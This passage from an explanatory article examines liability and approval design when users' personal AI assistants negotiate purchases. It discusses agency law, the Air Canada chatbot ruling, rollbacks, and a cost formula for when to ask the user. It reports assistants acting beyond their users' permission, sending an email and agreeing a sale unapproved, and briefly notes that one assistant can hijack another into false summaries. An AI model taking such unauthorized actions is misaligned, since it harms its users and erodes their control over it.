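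Human agents raise the same problem when they exceed their instructions. South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, the doctrine that holds a person responsible for an agent's actions when others reasonably believe the agent has that person's permission. In traditional agency law, that belief has to come from something the person said or did. The agent's own claim isn't enough, in law or in cryptography. Ana might create apparent authority by letting her assistant write from her email address. South and colleagues are uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI, and they see verifiable delegation as a way to depend on it less.

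### Who pays for a mistake

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involved a company's own chatbot. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, although the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

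In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

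The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind other courts. It also based the award on a careless false statement, without finding that the chatbot had made a contract. The reasoning could still matter to Ben. If his assistant wrongly tells Ana that the chain is new, he is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the assistant. But a court might expect less of him than of an airline, because an individual has much less control over another company's product than an airline has over its own website.

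A case from Singapore came closer to a deal between two assistants. In 2017, after a technical fault, trading programs on the Quoine cryptocurrency platform exchanged Bitcoin and Ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. The court had to decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake. Because the program that profited only followed fixed instructions, the court examined what its programmer had known when writing it. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes down in advance how it will negotiate.

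No court seems to have ruled on a bargain between two users' personal assistants, so Ana's contract with the maker of her assistant may matter a great deal. According to Zeeb, who works for Vellum, a competitor, Instinct's terms of service authorize it to make binding agreements for the user, make the user responsible for the consequences, send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions.

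Ben never agreed to those terms, but he could cite them as evidence that Ana had authorized her assistant. The terms also make it harder for Ana to recover her loss from the company. Instinct's privacy policy warns users not to rely on the assistant for actions that need financial or legal judgment, as making a binding agreement often does.

Other protections have gaps too. A new EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for overpaying for a bicycle. In the United States, a debit card payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card to the person who made it. Whether an assistant counts as such a person is unsettled, so Ana's bank may not refund a purchase her assistant made because it misunderstood her.

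Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which are systems for undoing an agent's actions. Two users could agree in advance that a sale would be void if an independent checker found that one assistant had hijacked the other. Rollbacks work well for money in an account, but not for a leaked address. Sellers would also find it hard to plan if any sale might be undone.

Easy rollbacks could also make users and makers careless, because somebody else would bear the cost. Chan and colleagues propose insurance with premiums and deductibles, so Ana might pay the first $20 of any mistake. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, commenting on their paper, notes that it is still unclear how a right to undo a deal would fit with existing legal rules on an agent's authority.

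### When an assistant should ask first

Ana could avoid many of these problems by approving everything herself, but then she would have little use for an assistant. Reading everything it writes is even less realistic. Anthropic found in October 2026 that even its non-technical staff would need half the work week to read all their agents' output. Ana's errands produce less text than an office job, but she probably doesn't want to spend her evenings reading it.

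An assistant's maker can instead decide when the assistant should ask the user before acting, based on how much is at stake and how easily the user could reverse the action.

| Action | At stake | Reversible? | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a collection time | Very little | Yes | Act, and mention it later |
| Buy a $15 lock with free returns | A little money | Yes | Act within a monthly limit |
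| Book a $400 hotel room with free cancellation | A lot of money | Until the deadline | Act, tell the user at once and send a reminder before the deadline |
| Give a stranger the user's home address | Safety | No | Ask |
| Pay a stranger $120 | Some money | Rarely | Ask, or use a narrow mandate |

A simple calculation shows why an assistant should keep its questions for the actions in the last two rows. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action contains a mistake, *q* the probability that the user notices it when asked, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

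*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 5 percent of such deals contain a mistake, that Ana would notice 80 percent of those mistakes if asked, and that a mistake costs her $60 on average. Suppose also that she would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption. Asking her about the bicycle saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $60 = $2.40, so the assistant should ask. A mistake about the returnable lock might cost her only $3, so asking about it would save 12 cents, which is less than the 50 cents she would pay to avoid the interruption.

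Now suppose her assistant asks about everything, thirty times a day. Ana starts tapping "approve" without reading and notices only 10 percent of the mistakes. Among so many unnecessary questions, even the important one about the bicycle saves only 30 cents, less than the interruption costs. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue, and Chan and colleagues compare it to the way people accept terms of service without reading them.

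An assistant that acts without asking saves its user many small interruptions, but one unwelcome action can lead the user to revoke all its permissions, in addition to any immediate loss. Zeeb reports that the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton disconnected Instinct from her email after it sent a message without checking with her, and wrote that one unauthorized action can reduce trust to zero. Matt Robb had not approved the sale of his keyboard when the buyer arrived at his house.

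Companies may not find the right balance by themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company that profits from transactions could be reluctant to let users restrict them. A second AI system can review actions in the user's place, as Meta's Sentinel does for Muse, but good review costs money and a cheaper reviewer will miss more.

The approval screen should take its contents from the record Ben's side signed, as AP2's trusted surface is meant to do, rather than from a summary by Ana's assistant. If the assistant has misunderstood the deal, its summary will contain the same misunderstanding, and if someone has hijacked the assistant, the summary may be deliberately false. The signed details can be short. "Bicycle, lock, no lights, $120, Ben's address, Saturday at 10 a.m." fits on a phone and takes a few seconds to check.

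Assistants don't have to pause the conversation to get approval, because ordinary language makes it easy to agree conditionally. Ana's assistant can write, "$120 with the lock, if Ana confirms by six this evening." Ben then knows that she hasn't committed yet and that he will have an answer by six. He may want the same right to confirm later, or he may sell to someone who can commit at once, so Ana has to decide whether waiting a few hours is worth the risk of losing the bicycle.
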